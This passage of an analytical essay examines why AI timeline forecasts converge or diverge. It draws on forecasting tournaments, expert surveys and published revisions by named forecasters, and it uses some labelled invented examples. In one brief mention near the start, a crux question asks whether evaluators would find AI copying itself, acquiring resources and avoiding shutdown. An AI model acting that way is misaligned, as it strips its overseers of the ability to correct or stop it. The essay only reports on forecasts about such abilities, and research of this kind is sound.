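The participants also looked for cruxes, which in this study were questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers should change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to an expected 21.48, a fall of about 5 per cent.

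To calculate this share, the researchers needed each person's probability of a yes and their estimate of the risk after each answer. In this invented example, the numbers also give 5 per cent:

| | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 40% | 25% | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 1% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 24 | 22.8 | 22.8 |

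Each forecaster's current risk estimate is the average of the two estimates they would give after learning the answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For the concerned forecaster, that is 0.4 × 27.4 + 0.6 × 23.4 = 25. Either answer narrows the gap between the forecasters from 24 points to 22.8, a fall of 5 per cent. If the gap after a yes differed from the gap after a no, we would average the two, weighted by how likely each answer was.

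The forecasters in the example move closer because they disagree about how likely a yes is. The sceptic thinks it less likely, so a yes would move the sceptic's risk estimate more than the concerned forecaster's, and a no would move it less. Both would put the risk 4 points higher after a yes than after a no, and their probabilities of a yes differ by 30 points, so the gap closes by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 points. If they gave a yes the same probability, they could not expect the answer to bring them closer on average, however important it was to both.

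The 5 per cent is therefore the share of their disagreement that the participants expected one future event to resolve. It doesn't measure how far they persuaded each other in 2023, and they may react differently when the event happens. But such a small share suggests that most of their disagreement wasn't about what AI would be able to do by 2030.

### Whether they disagreed about dates or danger

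The groups in the 2023 debate gave almost the same probability that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. The median was 90 per cent among sceptics and 88 per cent among concerned participants. Their timelines could still have differed, since forecasters with medians of 2035 and 2065 could both give a 90 per cent chance by 2100. In the tournament, the groups were 25.5 percentage points apart on whether Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 but about 12 points apart for 2100.

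The two groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. To meet the question's criterion, AI would have to dominate humans as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would count if people deferred to AI advisers that served their interests. The 405-year gap therefore reflects different views about who will be in control as well as different AGI timelines.

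Rosenberg and colleagues list the time until AI far surpasses humans in every relevant domain as one of the main sources of disagreement. The others are how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The groups' median forecasts of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer than their forecasts for 2100, at 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the concerned group. Part of the dispute about risk by 2100 was therefore about how soon harm would come.

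Different AGI timelines explain only a small part of the gap in risk, however. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* cites a survey conducted after the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters were asked to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose, but only to 1 per cent. AI experts who made the same assumption gave 6 per cent. Their timelines could still differ, since an expert may imagine AGI in 2035 and a superforecaster in 2065, but a sixfold difference probably has other causes too.

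### Why argument moved people so little

Perhaps colleagues don't move people much either, and the people in Nadia's laboratory agree mainly because of hiring and shared evidence. The debates make that explanation somewhat more plausible, because informed people listened to an opposing case for weeks and kept nearly the same forecasts.

The participants in the 2023 debate, though, expected their peers' views to matter. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think informational influence is the more likely reason, because people would assume that peers whose reasoning they trust had learned something surprising. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI forecasters pay attention to their peers' views, but it concerns only what participants expected to do. A participant may also have reasoned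 that any news big enough to change her peers' minds would have changed hers anyway.

**People may trust opponents less than colleagues.** If the two sides' errors are independent, giving an opponent's estimate a weight of 0.05 makes sense only if you think her typical error is more than four times yours. The participants had reasons for such distrust, since the sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps and the concerned group was more willing to rely on them. Superforecasters' timelines also narrowed in the tournament, which fits this explanation because they seem to have moved towards one another more readily than towards the experts. An experiment could test the explanation directly by giving forecasters the same argument and telling some it came from an ally and others it came from an opponent.

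Hearing an opponent's reasons can even make a forecaster give the opponent's view less weight. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent. He lowered it to between 20 and 25 per cent because the tournament's forecasts were much lower. But he felt less inclined to defer to them after reading about the arguments behind them, which he found weak. Nadia might likewise give less weight to a famous sceptic's date after hearing how he reached it.

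Many participants already had settled views. This is especially likely in the 2023 debate, because its sceptics had spent months discussing the same risks in the tournament. The researchers had in effect selected people whom the earlier arguments had failed to convince. The study didn't include newcomers without a timeline, who are probably the easiest to influence. But settled views may not fully explain the lack of convergence. Alexander suspects that many tournament participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and the two sides didn't converge there either.

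**The debates may have been too short or too shallow.** Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the tournament spread participants' efforts to persuade each other across 59 questions. The organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would surpass human ability. He also recalled that discussion mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Other participants remembered being tired by the time the superforecasters and experts met, and doubted that comment threads suited such a complicated subject.

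The 2023 debate removed some of these problems. It dealt only with AI, included video calls and took up far more of each person's time, and members of each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics spent more than twice as long on it as the concerned group, yet changed their forecasts less. A simple lack of understanding is therefore a poor explanation for why they didn't change them more. Long acquaintance may still influence a forecast in ways that 80 hours of organised argument can't. If Nadia talks about timelines with her colleagues for two hours a week, she will reach 80 hours in less than a year, and by then she will also know which of them tend to be right.

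McCluskey's account also shows how spending time with like-minded people can make a person worse at persuading outsiders. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where many people expect advanced AI soon, that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress was hype. When he met such people in the tournament, he wasn't prepared to explain why he disagreed. An expert who hears only colleagues with short timelines may likewise lose the habit of defending the parts of the argument they all accept.

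**People may change their minds about dates more easily than about danger.** A forecast of catastrophe depends on when AI arrives, but also on its goals, what it could do to people and how governments will react. The disagreement also reflected general views about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. An argument about AI hardware might well change someone's AGI date without settling that dispute. Even so, the two groups remained 14 years apart on the date of advanced AI, so the debate's focus on danger explains at most part of their failure to agree.

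**Group loyalty may have stopped people from changing their minds.** The 2023 study divided people into two labelled camps, and some tournament participants suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. The forecasts show no sign that the camps hardened. The highest forecast among the concerned fell from 65 to 55 per cent, and the highest among the sceptics fell from 3 to 2 per cent. Several sceptics also resisted their label, saying that they were worried about AI and that a 1 per cent risk was high. Still, neither study can rule out that loyalty kept people from changing their forecasts without making them more extreme.

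Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe when they face little risk of soon being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. In the tournament, people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also expected other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk to be higher than they were. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated it. If slow feedback lets opponents keep their old forecasts, it can also let colleagues who agree about AGI keep confirming one another's dates for years.

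## Surveys of whom forecasters follow and how groups differ

Some surveys ask people whose AI timelines they follow, and others compare the dates that different groups give. Both kinds provide direct evidence about timelines, but most question each person only once, so they can show that colleagues agree but not why.

### Whom forecasters said they followed in 2022

In October 2022 Sam Clarke ran a survey to test his suspicion that most timelines came from a few people. He advertised it on the Effective Altruism Forum, and anyone could answer. Clarke asked the 91 respondents, who used that forum or LessWrong, whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. He and a collaborator, McCaffary, published the results in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023).

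Respondents most often named themselves, meaning that they relied on their independent impressions, or Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written Bio Anchors, a long report on when AI might transform the world. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Each of these four came up roughly twice as often as anyone further down the list, or more. When Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the overall picture stayed the same.

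Several of these people reason from similar assumptions, so Clarke and McCaffary also counted them in clusters. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report in one cluster, Yudkowsky and his research institute in another, and Kokotajlo in a third. A respondent who listed Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano may have been following little more than one independent opinion. If those three people's errors correlated at 0.8 (an invented figure), their effective number of sources would be 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15.

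Following the same few people doesn't necessarily make timelines short. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) lists Cotra's 2022 median as 2040. Adopting that date would have made Nadia's 2045 forecast only five years earlier, and it would have made a 2030 forecast for AGI ten years later.

The 91 volunteers probably don't represent users of the two forums, or everyone who discusses timelines. The survey recorded how respondents ranked their sources but not how much weight they gave each one, and respondents had to decide for themselves how much they must check a view before it counts as their own. One reader suspected that people like to claim independent views even when they answer anonymously, and suggested the heading "Who do people claim to defer to?" One respondent later admitted that their own "inside view" owed a lot to the people around them.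 Another commenter thought that some of the less popular sources probably defer to the more popular ones. If so, respondents depended on even fewer sources than the results suggest.

The survey shows little about colleagues in particular, because a respondent who heard Cotra's date from a colleague would probably have named Cotra rather than the colleague.

The ranking also covers only one month, just before ChatGPT came out. Kokotajlo has since become much better known through *AI 2027*, and people may follow different forecasters now. Even then, as one reader pointed out, Epoch AI had given more weight to the published timelines of Metaculus and a forecasting group called Samotsvety than the respondents did, and less to Cotra's.

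### How far apart the groups are

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at any of six leading AI venues. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50 per cent chance that labour would be fully automated by 2098.

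Two more recent surveys found shorter timelines:

| Group | Asked in | Milestone | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning authors | December 2024 | AI better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| Leaders in AI safety and related fields | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90 per cent of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| AI researchers polled by Cybernews | October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Three to five years away |

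The safety leaders were 59 people at a summit on existential risk. Of the 103 respondents to the Cybernews poll, 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

The safety leaders' date is nine years earlier than the machine-learning authors' date. But the authors answered 14 months before the safety leaders did, and their date had moved five years closer in the 14 months before that. At that rate, it would have reached 2037 by February 2026. The difference in milestones could easily account for the remaining four years, because automating 90 per cent of roles is easier than beating people at everything. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests that social factors may explain little of the nine-year gap.

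The form of the question can make a bigger difference than that. In 2023, AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how likely the milestone was by certain years, and asked the other half in which year its probability would reach certain levels. Grace and colleagues report that the first half gave the milestone an even chance in 34 years and the second half in 17. Since AI Impacts split the respondents at random, the form of the question must have caused most of that difference.

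The safety leaders agreed closely, and half of their dates fell between 2031 and 2036. Selection probably explains some of this agreement. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their beliefs, told them to read memos by central figures in the community and then polled them. One of the people who ran the survey replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos. Their exchange was about which risks need more resources, but the same uncertainty applies to the dates.

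Superforecasters' median forecast was 14 years later than the AI experts' in the 2022 tournament, but three years earlier on the June 2026 panel. The two studies used different milestones and different experts, so this reversal doesn't show that either group changed its mind.

Laboratory staff matter most to Nadia's case, but AI Impacts probably surveys too few of them. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks leading AI companies have published less in recent years at the venues it samples from. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent in both industry and academia gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. That comparison doesn't cover timelines, and most people in the AI industry work outside the few laboratories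 trying to build AGI.

The gap between what laboratory staff and outsiders know may also grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, the timelines of laboratory staff and academics could diverge further even without social pressure.

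AI Impacts' surveys give a rough idea of how far Nadia might have moved if she had stayed at her university. In 2022, machine-learning authors expected AI to beat people at every task by 2060. That date was 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the December 2024 survey. An expert who joined a laboratory in mid-2022 and cut 18 years from her timeline by the end of 2024 would have moved no further than the field as a whole. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of news, because the wider field also talks about timelines and AI Impacts surveyed a new sample each time.

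### Whether people who have thought more give earlier dates

If talking about AGI shortens timelines, researchers who have talked about it a lot should give earlier dates. AI Impacts asks a related question about how much thought people have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. According to its *FAQ*, the options range from "very little" to "a great deal", and the example for "a little" is that the subject "has come up in conversation a few times". The answers don't show whether someone argues about AGI at work every day or reads about it alone.

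An earlier version of the report on the 2023 survey, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), relates how much respondents had thought about the subject to their views about AI's effects, but not to their forecast dates. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median 9 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, compared with 5 per cent among those who had thought about it little or very little. The difference is much bigger in one table, where 71 per cent of the first group and 34 per cent of the second gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance. But those figures are hard to reconcile with the result for all respondents, only 38 per cent of whom gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

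Even the smaller difference may not be an effect of thinking about AI, because, as Grace and colleagues point out, people who are worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

Neither years in the field nor number of citations made a significant difference to the dates researchers gave in this survey. Spending longer in AI research therefore doesn't seem to shorten timelines much, though a typical AI department isn't made up of people who expect AGI soon. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than the rest. In their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues also found that researchers educated in Asia gave significantly earlier dates than those educated in North America. Colleagues could have caused this difference, but so could education, language or the kinds of people who go into AI research in each region.

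### What experts think their peers believe

An expert may be wrong about what colleagues believe, especially if some of them don't say it. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) tested whether experts could predict their peers' forecasts. They surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants estimated the probability that such systems would exist by 2040, then predicted the median answer in their own expert group. Part of their pay depended on how accurate these predictions were. The question wasn't about AGI, so the results apply to AGI timelines only by analogy.

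| Group | People | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and science | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasting | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

AI experts underestimated their group's median by 18 percentage points, and Caviola and Saad calculated a 1 per cent probability that a difference that large would arise by chance. They suggest that social or professional pressure may stop people from expressing short timelines for digital minds in some settings, which would make such views seem rarer than they are. They also suggest that participants may have believed that they had special insight, or that their peers were generally too cautious. Another possibility they raise is that the survey attracted people with short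 timelines and participants didn't allow for that.

The average predictions in the table all lie between 30 and 42 per cent, while the actual medians range from 15 to 50.5 per cent. A simpler explanation may therefore be that most participants had little idea how their own group differed from experts in general, and so guessed about a third. Groups with high medians would then underestimate their own median and the forecasters would overestimate theirs, as they did, even if nobody was hiding anything.

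If social pressure affects what people say about AI timelines, it could work in the opposite direction in Nadia's laboratory. Colleagues who privately expect AGI in 2035 might all say "2029" at lunch because each thinks everyone else believes it. An anonymous poll could check this by collecting each person's own date and their guess at the typical date in the laboratory.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked people how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Of 671 respondents, 44 per cent said "not much", 46 per cent "a moderate amount" and 10 per cent "a lot". But respondents' dates varied widely, so some of those who answered "not much" must have been far from the middle.

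Some published forecasts are partly predictions about other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of panel members would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI, and the average answer was 23 per cent. Someone certain that progress will be rapid could give that answer if she expected most of the panel to choose another scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported the figure as the probability of the rapid scenario and later corrected the wording.

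### Asking the same people twice

Selection can make a group's views differ widely from those of other groups before anyone tries to persuade its members. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Before the event, their mean probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers. The paper gives several likely reasons, including the self-selected audience, slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys. Someone who polled the audience only after the event might have attributed the whole difference to the speakers.

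Researchers can also ask experts again after showing them their peers' views. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts anonymously rated 24 AI risks over three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing their peers' reasoning. A similar study of timelines could measure peer influence by showing peers' answers to only a random subset of experts.

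The effect of spending years among colleagues is harder to study. The most useful survey would record people's timelines before they joined a laboratory, a fellowship or the AI community in a new city, and again a year or two later. It would compare any changes with those among people who applied but did not go. None of the surveys described here makes that comparison.

### Why a gap does not show influence

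In 1993 the economist Charles Manski described the reflection problem. A researcher who sees that people's views match their group's average can't tell from this alone whether the group influenced them, because the average is made up of their own views. Similarly, an observer who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell whether a person was causing her reflection to move or the reverse.

For example, imagine that the average date is 2045 at a university and 2035 at a laboratory. Each laboratory employee's date is earlier than 2045 by some number of years for her own reasons, plus a fraction b of the average shift among her colleagues. The average shift is 10 years, so:

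10 = average shift from people's own reasons + b × 10

People's own reasons explain all ten years if b is 0, but only five if b is 0.5, because mutual influence then doubles the effect of those reasons. The averages fit either value. Individual forecasts wouldn't help distinguish the two, because in this model influence moves everyone in the laboratory by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

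Even if a researcher could measure each person's own reasons, it would still be hard to isolate the influence of colleagues' forecasts. The people with the shortest timelines may also have seen the most impressive unreleased models, and their forecasts depend on what they know. A newcomer who moves towards their timelines might be responding to the forecasts or to that knowledge.

Asking people before and after they move helps, but the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 why it may not be enough. People choose their associates partly for traits that researchers don't measure, and those same traits can affect how their views change later. Without further assumptions, a researcher can't separate the effect of such traits from influence. These invented data show the problem:

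| | Median in early 2024 | Median in early 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, who joined a laboratory | 2045 | 2033 | 12 years earlier |
| Ines, who stayed at a university | 2045 | 2041 | 4 years earlier |
| Tom, who joined a laboratory | 2050 | 2040 | 10 years earlier |
| Omar, who stayed at a university | 2050 | 2046 | 4 years earlier |

Priya and Ines started with the same date, as did Tom and Omar, but Priya and Tom joined laboratories and moved an average of seven years further than the other two. Their new colleagues may have caused the whole difference. Alternatively, Priya and Tom may always have considered benchmark scores strong evidence of progress towards AGI, while Ines and Omar considered them weak evidence. That belief would have made a laboratory job more attractive to Priya and Tom, and made them react more strongly to two years of rising scores wherever they worked.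 In that case, their colleagues may have had no effect.

The survey could test the second explanation by asking everyone in 2024 how much a given benchmark result would change their timeline, but other traits that nobody thought to ask about might also matter. A fellowship with more good applicants than places could account for all such traits by choosing among those applicants at random and asking both the chosen and the rejected for a timeline before the fellowship and a year after it. Any difference between the two groups beyond chance would then be an effect of the fellowship, though that effect would combine the influence of colleagues' timelines with that of everything else the fellows saw and learned there.

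## Forecasters' own accounts and published revisions

Unlike most survey respondents, a few AI forecasters have published their timelines repeatedly over several years. Some have explained why they changed their forecasts and whose views they follow. These accounts are direct evidence about how forecasters revise their AI timelines. But they come from a handful of people who weren't randomly assigned their colleagues, so, like medical case reports, they are weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial. For each revision, it helps to ask what reason the forecaster gave, what public evidence had just appeared, and whether the new forecast was closer to those of close colleagues.

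### Three forecasters in 2023

*AI Timelines* is a three-hour written discussion from 2023 between Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, published by Habryka, who runs LessWrong. Each of the three forecasters had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. They gave medians for when AI would be able to do 99 per cent of the jobs people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

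Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power advanced AI will need and when companies will have it. Kokotajlo said he had compared about half a dozen methods in 2020, while forming his independent impression, and had found Cotra's the best, though he then used different numbers in it. Erdil gave only a 50 per cent chance that, in 30 years, he would think such a model had captured most of what mattered. He said he would have more or less agreed with Cotra if he had fully trusted it. Much of the gap between Cotra's forecast of 13 years and Erdil's of 40 therefore came from how much each trusted this kind of model.

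Cotra put the chance that AI would reach the milestone while companies could still expand training quickly just by spending more at about 25 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it at about 50. She remarked that the gap was roughly one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about. Moving from 25 to 50 per cent triples the odds, and a few favourable conversations could cause that shift without the forecaster noticing.

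Near the end, Kokotajlo described a scenario in which AI improves quickly and reaches AGI in late 2026. All three said how likely they would think AGI by 2027 if events followed it up to a given point:

| Point reached in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Useful general assistants, late 2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| AI doubles the productivity of AI companies' researchers, late 2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
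| AI does nearly all of a company's AI research, early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo and Erdil start 44 percentage points apart and are 60 points apart by late 2025 in the scenario, despite seeing the same events. But the forecasters' odds rise by similar factors over that period, 9-fold for Kokotajlo, 12-fold for Cotra and about 7-fold for Erdil. So they expected to react to this evidence in much the same way, and differed mainly in where they began. The answers are rough because Cotra and Erdil both found the scenario's steps ambiguous.

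Habryka recorded no revised medians at the end, so the discussion can't show whether anyone persuaded anyone. It does show that the people these forecasters argued with influenced their thinking. Kokotajlo admitted he had assumed that governments and companies would not slow AI by more than a year. He had mostly argued with people whose timelines were decades longer than his, so a delay of a few years had never seemed worth investigating. Cotra said she probably gave the most weight to the researcher Carl Shulman, because he had most often been right when they disagreed. She also counted Kokotajlo among a small group whose views in 2020 had been more correct than hers. She chose whom to follow by their track records, as the Good Judgment Project did when selecting superforecasters, but she relied on memory rather than scores.

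### What moved them afterwards

In early 2025 the three returned to the discussion in its comments, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

| | View in 2023 | View in early 2025 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2027 | AI did better on agent benchmarks than he expected, but big new models came more slowly |
| Cotra | 13 years | Substantially shorter, close to Greenblatt's | Progress on tasks lasting a few hours was almost twice as fast as she expected |
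| Greenblatt | Slightly shorter than Cotra's | About halfway between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's 2023 views | Faster benchmark progress, and OpenAI's reasoning models |
| Erdil | 40 years | 30 years | AI companies' revenue, among other things |

Greenblatt took his halfway point as a geometric mean, which for 4 and 13 years is about 7.

Erdil's reason is easy to check. In 2023 he wrote that individual AI companies might have annual revenues of about $30 billion in ten years. Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and, if revenue kept tripling, would make around $30 billion in 2026. Erdil replied that he found this point particularly salient. Public evidence had contradicted his written prediction, so he had good reason to change his forecast whatever his friends thought. Although someone with a much shorter timeline drew his attention to that evidence, this looks like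 persuasion rather than deference.

Erdil also changed his forecast less than it seems. His timeline was ten times as long as Kokotajlo's in 2023, and it was still more than ten times as long because Kokotajlo's median was still 2027.

Cotra gave technical and social reasons. After the discussion, she funded several benchmarks of tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master them in two to three years, but it seemed likely to need only one to one and a half. Another commenter disputed part of this evidence, noting that in one set of tests AI models had failed nearly all the hacking tasks that took people more than 40 minutes. Someone else replied that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so a typical expert would need much longer.

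She then wrote that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research. They understood the arguments she cared about as well as she did and had far more experience with the latest AI systems, which she still didn't use regularly in her work. This is a sensible reason to defer, but Greenblatt referred readers to Cotra's comment about benchmarks when he explained his own revision, so someone who consulted both would hear two people with similar timelines citing each other.

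Another of Cotra's remarks is the clearest account of social influence in the exchange. AI agents were still useless to her personally, and she wondered whether this meant that impressive benchmark results would have less real-world effect than optimists expected. Her own intuitions were closer to those of a more sceptical commenter, but she was "largely deferring to the consensus in my local social circle" that the issue wasn't a big deal. Her independent impression on this point would have given her a longer timeline. She didn't say by how much, and thought the issue had little effect on her forecast. Yet she told Kokotajlo that if working personal assistants had arrived when she expected them, her timeline would have been as short as his.

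She had also talked to many sceptics who argued that AI would be too unreliable for people to use widely, and she said she now took this argument more seriously because it matched her experience. Kokotajlo remained dismissive of the argument.

A year later Cotra's timelines were shorter than Greenblatt's, so she was no longer simply following him, though she may still have been combining his view with other considerations. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt compares their medians for two milestones. For the point at which an AI company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020, his median was early 2031 and hers was early 2030. For a broader milestone that includes manufacturing, his was late 2034 and hers was mid-2032, although his version was somewhat more demanding because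 it also covered the ability to win wars.

Greenblatt's own timeline had shortened too. In early 2026 he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under 30. He said that several new models had exceeded his expectations and that one of his written predictions had been too low. He had predicted that AI would handle easily checked software tasks about 4 times as long as those in METR's tests, and he now thought the figure was about 20 times. Some of his evidence came from his own experiments, and some from METR and Epoch AI results that were not yet public. A well-connected forecaster can therefore revise a forecast before outsiders see the evidence, and they could easily mistake the revision for following the crowd.

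He also called his estimates unstable, and said that a week of further thought had moved him moderately towards longer timelines. A small effect of colleagues would be very hard to detect in forecasts that vary this much from week to week.

### Eli Lifland beside Daniel Kokotajlo

Eli Lifland comes closest to Nadia's situation. He began working with Kokotajlo on what became *AI 2027* in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 and his own was much later. He has published a series of medians for AGI, or for AI that outperforms top experts, usually with a reason:

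| Date of forecast | Median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | Mid-2030s | |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model gave earlier dates than he expected, and AI did better on a METR test of research engineering |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
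| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | 2035 | Adjustments to the new model's output |

The first date comes from Lifland's interview with Filan in *50*, an episode of an AI safety podcast. Lifland said that working on the forecast had shortened his timeline, though not as far as Kokotajlo's. With this date included, the series shows him moving about four years towards Kokotajlo and then four years back. The later dates alone would seem to show him mostly moving away.

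The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts is more informative than either forecast alone, because public news can move both. In early 2024 they were about eight years apart. By the time the two published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier, to 2031, which narrowed the gap to three years. If we treat each man's first median as advice to the other, Lifland gave Kokotajlo's view a weight of about 0.5, and Kokotajlo gave Lifland's about 0.13. Two people who influenced each other would produce this pattern.

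But Cotra and Greenblatt, who worked elsewhere, also shortened their timelines that year, so Lifland might have moved almost as far without Kokotajlo. His later moves are also hard to explain by conformity, since he went from 2031 to 2035 while sharing a project with Kokotajlo, whose median was still earlier than his. At least some of the corrections behind his July revision probably came from outside the group, since an online critic called titotal had found mistakes in its model. The group paid titotal $500 but still rejected the critic's main conclusions.

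However, Lifland may have been moving with a wider group. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, recalls that short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that in the second half of the year people's forecasts moved to even later dates than before. He asked whether this was partly "vibes and mood". Lifland's dates followed the same pattern. Kokotajlo's median also moved later, to about 2031 by early 2026 for a roughly similar milestone. The gap between them was then about four years, barely wider than before, so Kokotajlo had himself made most of Lifland's move away from Kokotajlo's old date.

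Lifland mainly credits the modelling, but other people's opinions can enter a forecast through a model. The first version of the model extrapolated METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long a person would take. Lifland had to decide whether that length would keep doubling at a steady rate or whether each doubling would come faster than the last. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks and the length doubles every seven months. Fourteen doublings would take just over eight years and bring AI to tasks that need about eight years of a person's working time. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, all fourteen would take only four and a half years.

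He told Filan that he had thought faster doublings more likely, but he wasn't sure how much the data supported this, and a number of other people seemed to disagree. He therefore gave 45 per cent to faster doublings, 45 per cent to a steady pace and 10 per cent to a slowdown. In the group's newer model, he put about 90 per cent on faster doublings. His first model therefore already included some deference to other people's views, which lengthened the forecast.

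Working together affected what the colleagues published. *AI 2027* used Kokotajlo's date because the group meant the scenario to represent his view. They kept that date after he changed his mind because rewriting a nearly finished draft would have taken too long. Lifland later said it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his own median and Kokotajlo's. Readers could easily have assumed that several of the scenario's authors had a median of 2027, but none of the three main authors is known to have held that median by the time it was published.

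Newspapers have also mixed up the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports substantial errors in articles about its new model. To reduce the confusion, the group changed the default dates on its website from those based on Lifland's assumptions to those based on Kokotajlo's.

### Moving together in 2026

In April 2026 both men moved their median forecasts for an automated coder earlier, Kokotajlo's to mid-2028. They were using the same model and the same METR data, which may explain why they revised in the same direction at the same time, even if neither influenced the other.

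Both forecasters may start with the model's date and add their own adjustments. Lifland did this in January 2026, when he put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did. In that case, if new data make the model's date a year earlier, both forecasts also become a year earlier, even if the two men haven't spoken for months. The shared change isn't evidence of social influence. It also doesn't provide two independent confirmations that AGI is closer, since an error in the data or the model would mislead both men.

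Greenblatt had revised his forecast a few weeks earlier. He worked for a different organisation and cited new models that anyone could use, which makes it more plausible that the three men were responding to the same evidence. But they read one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

### Forecasters on their own deference

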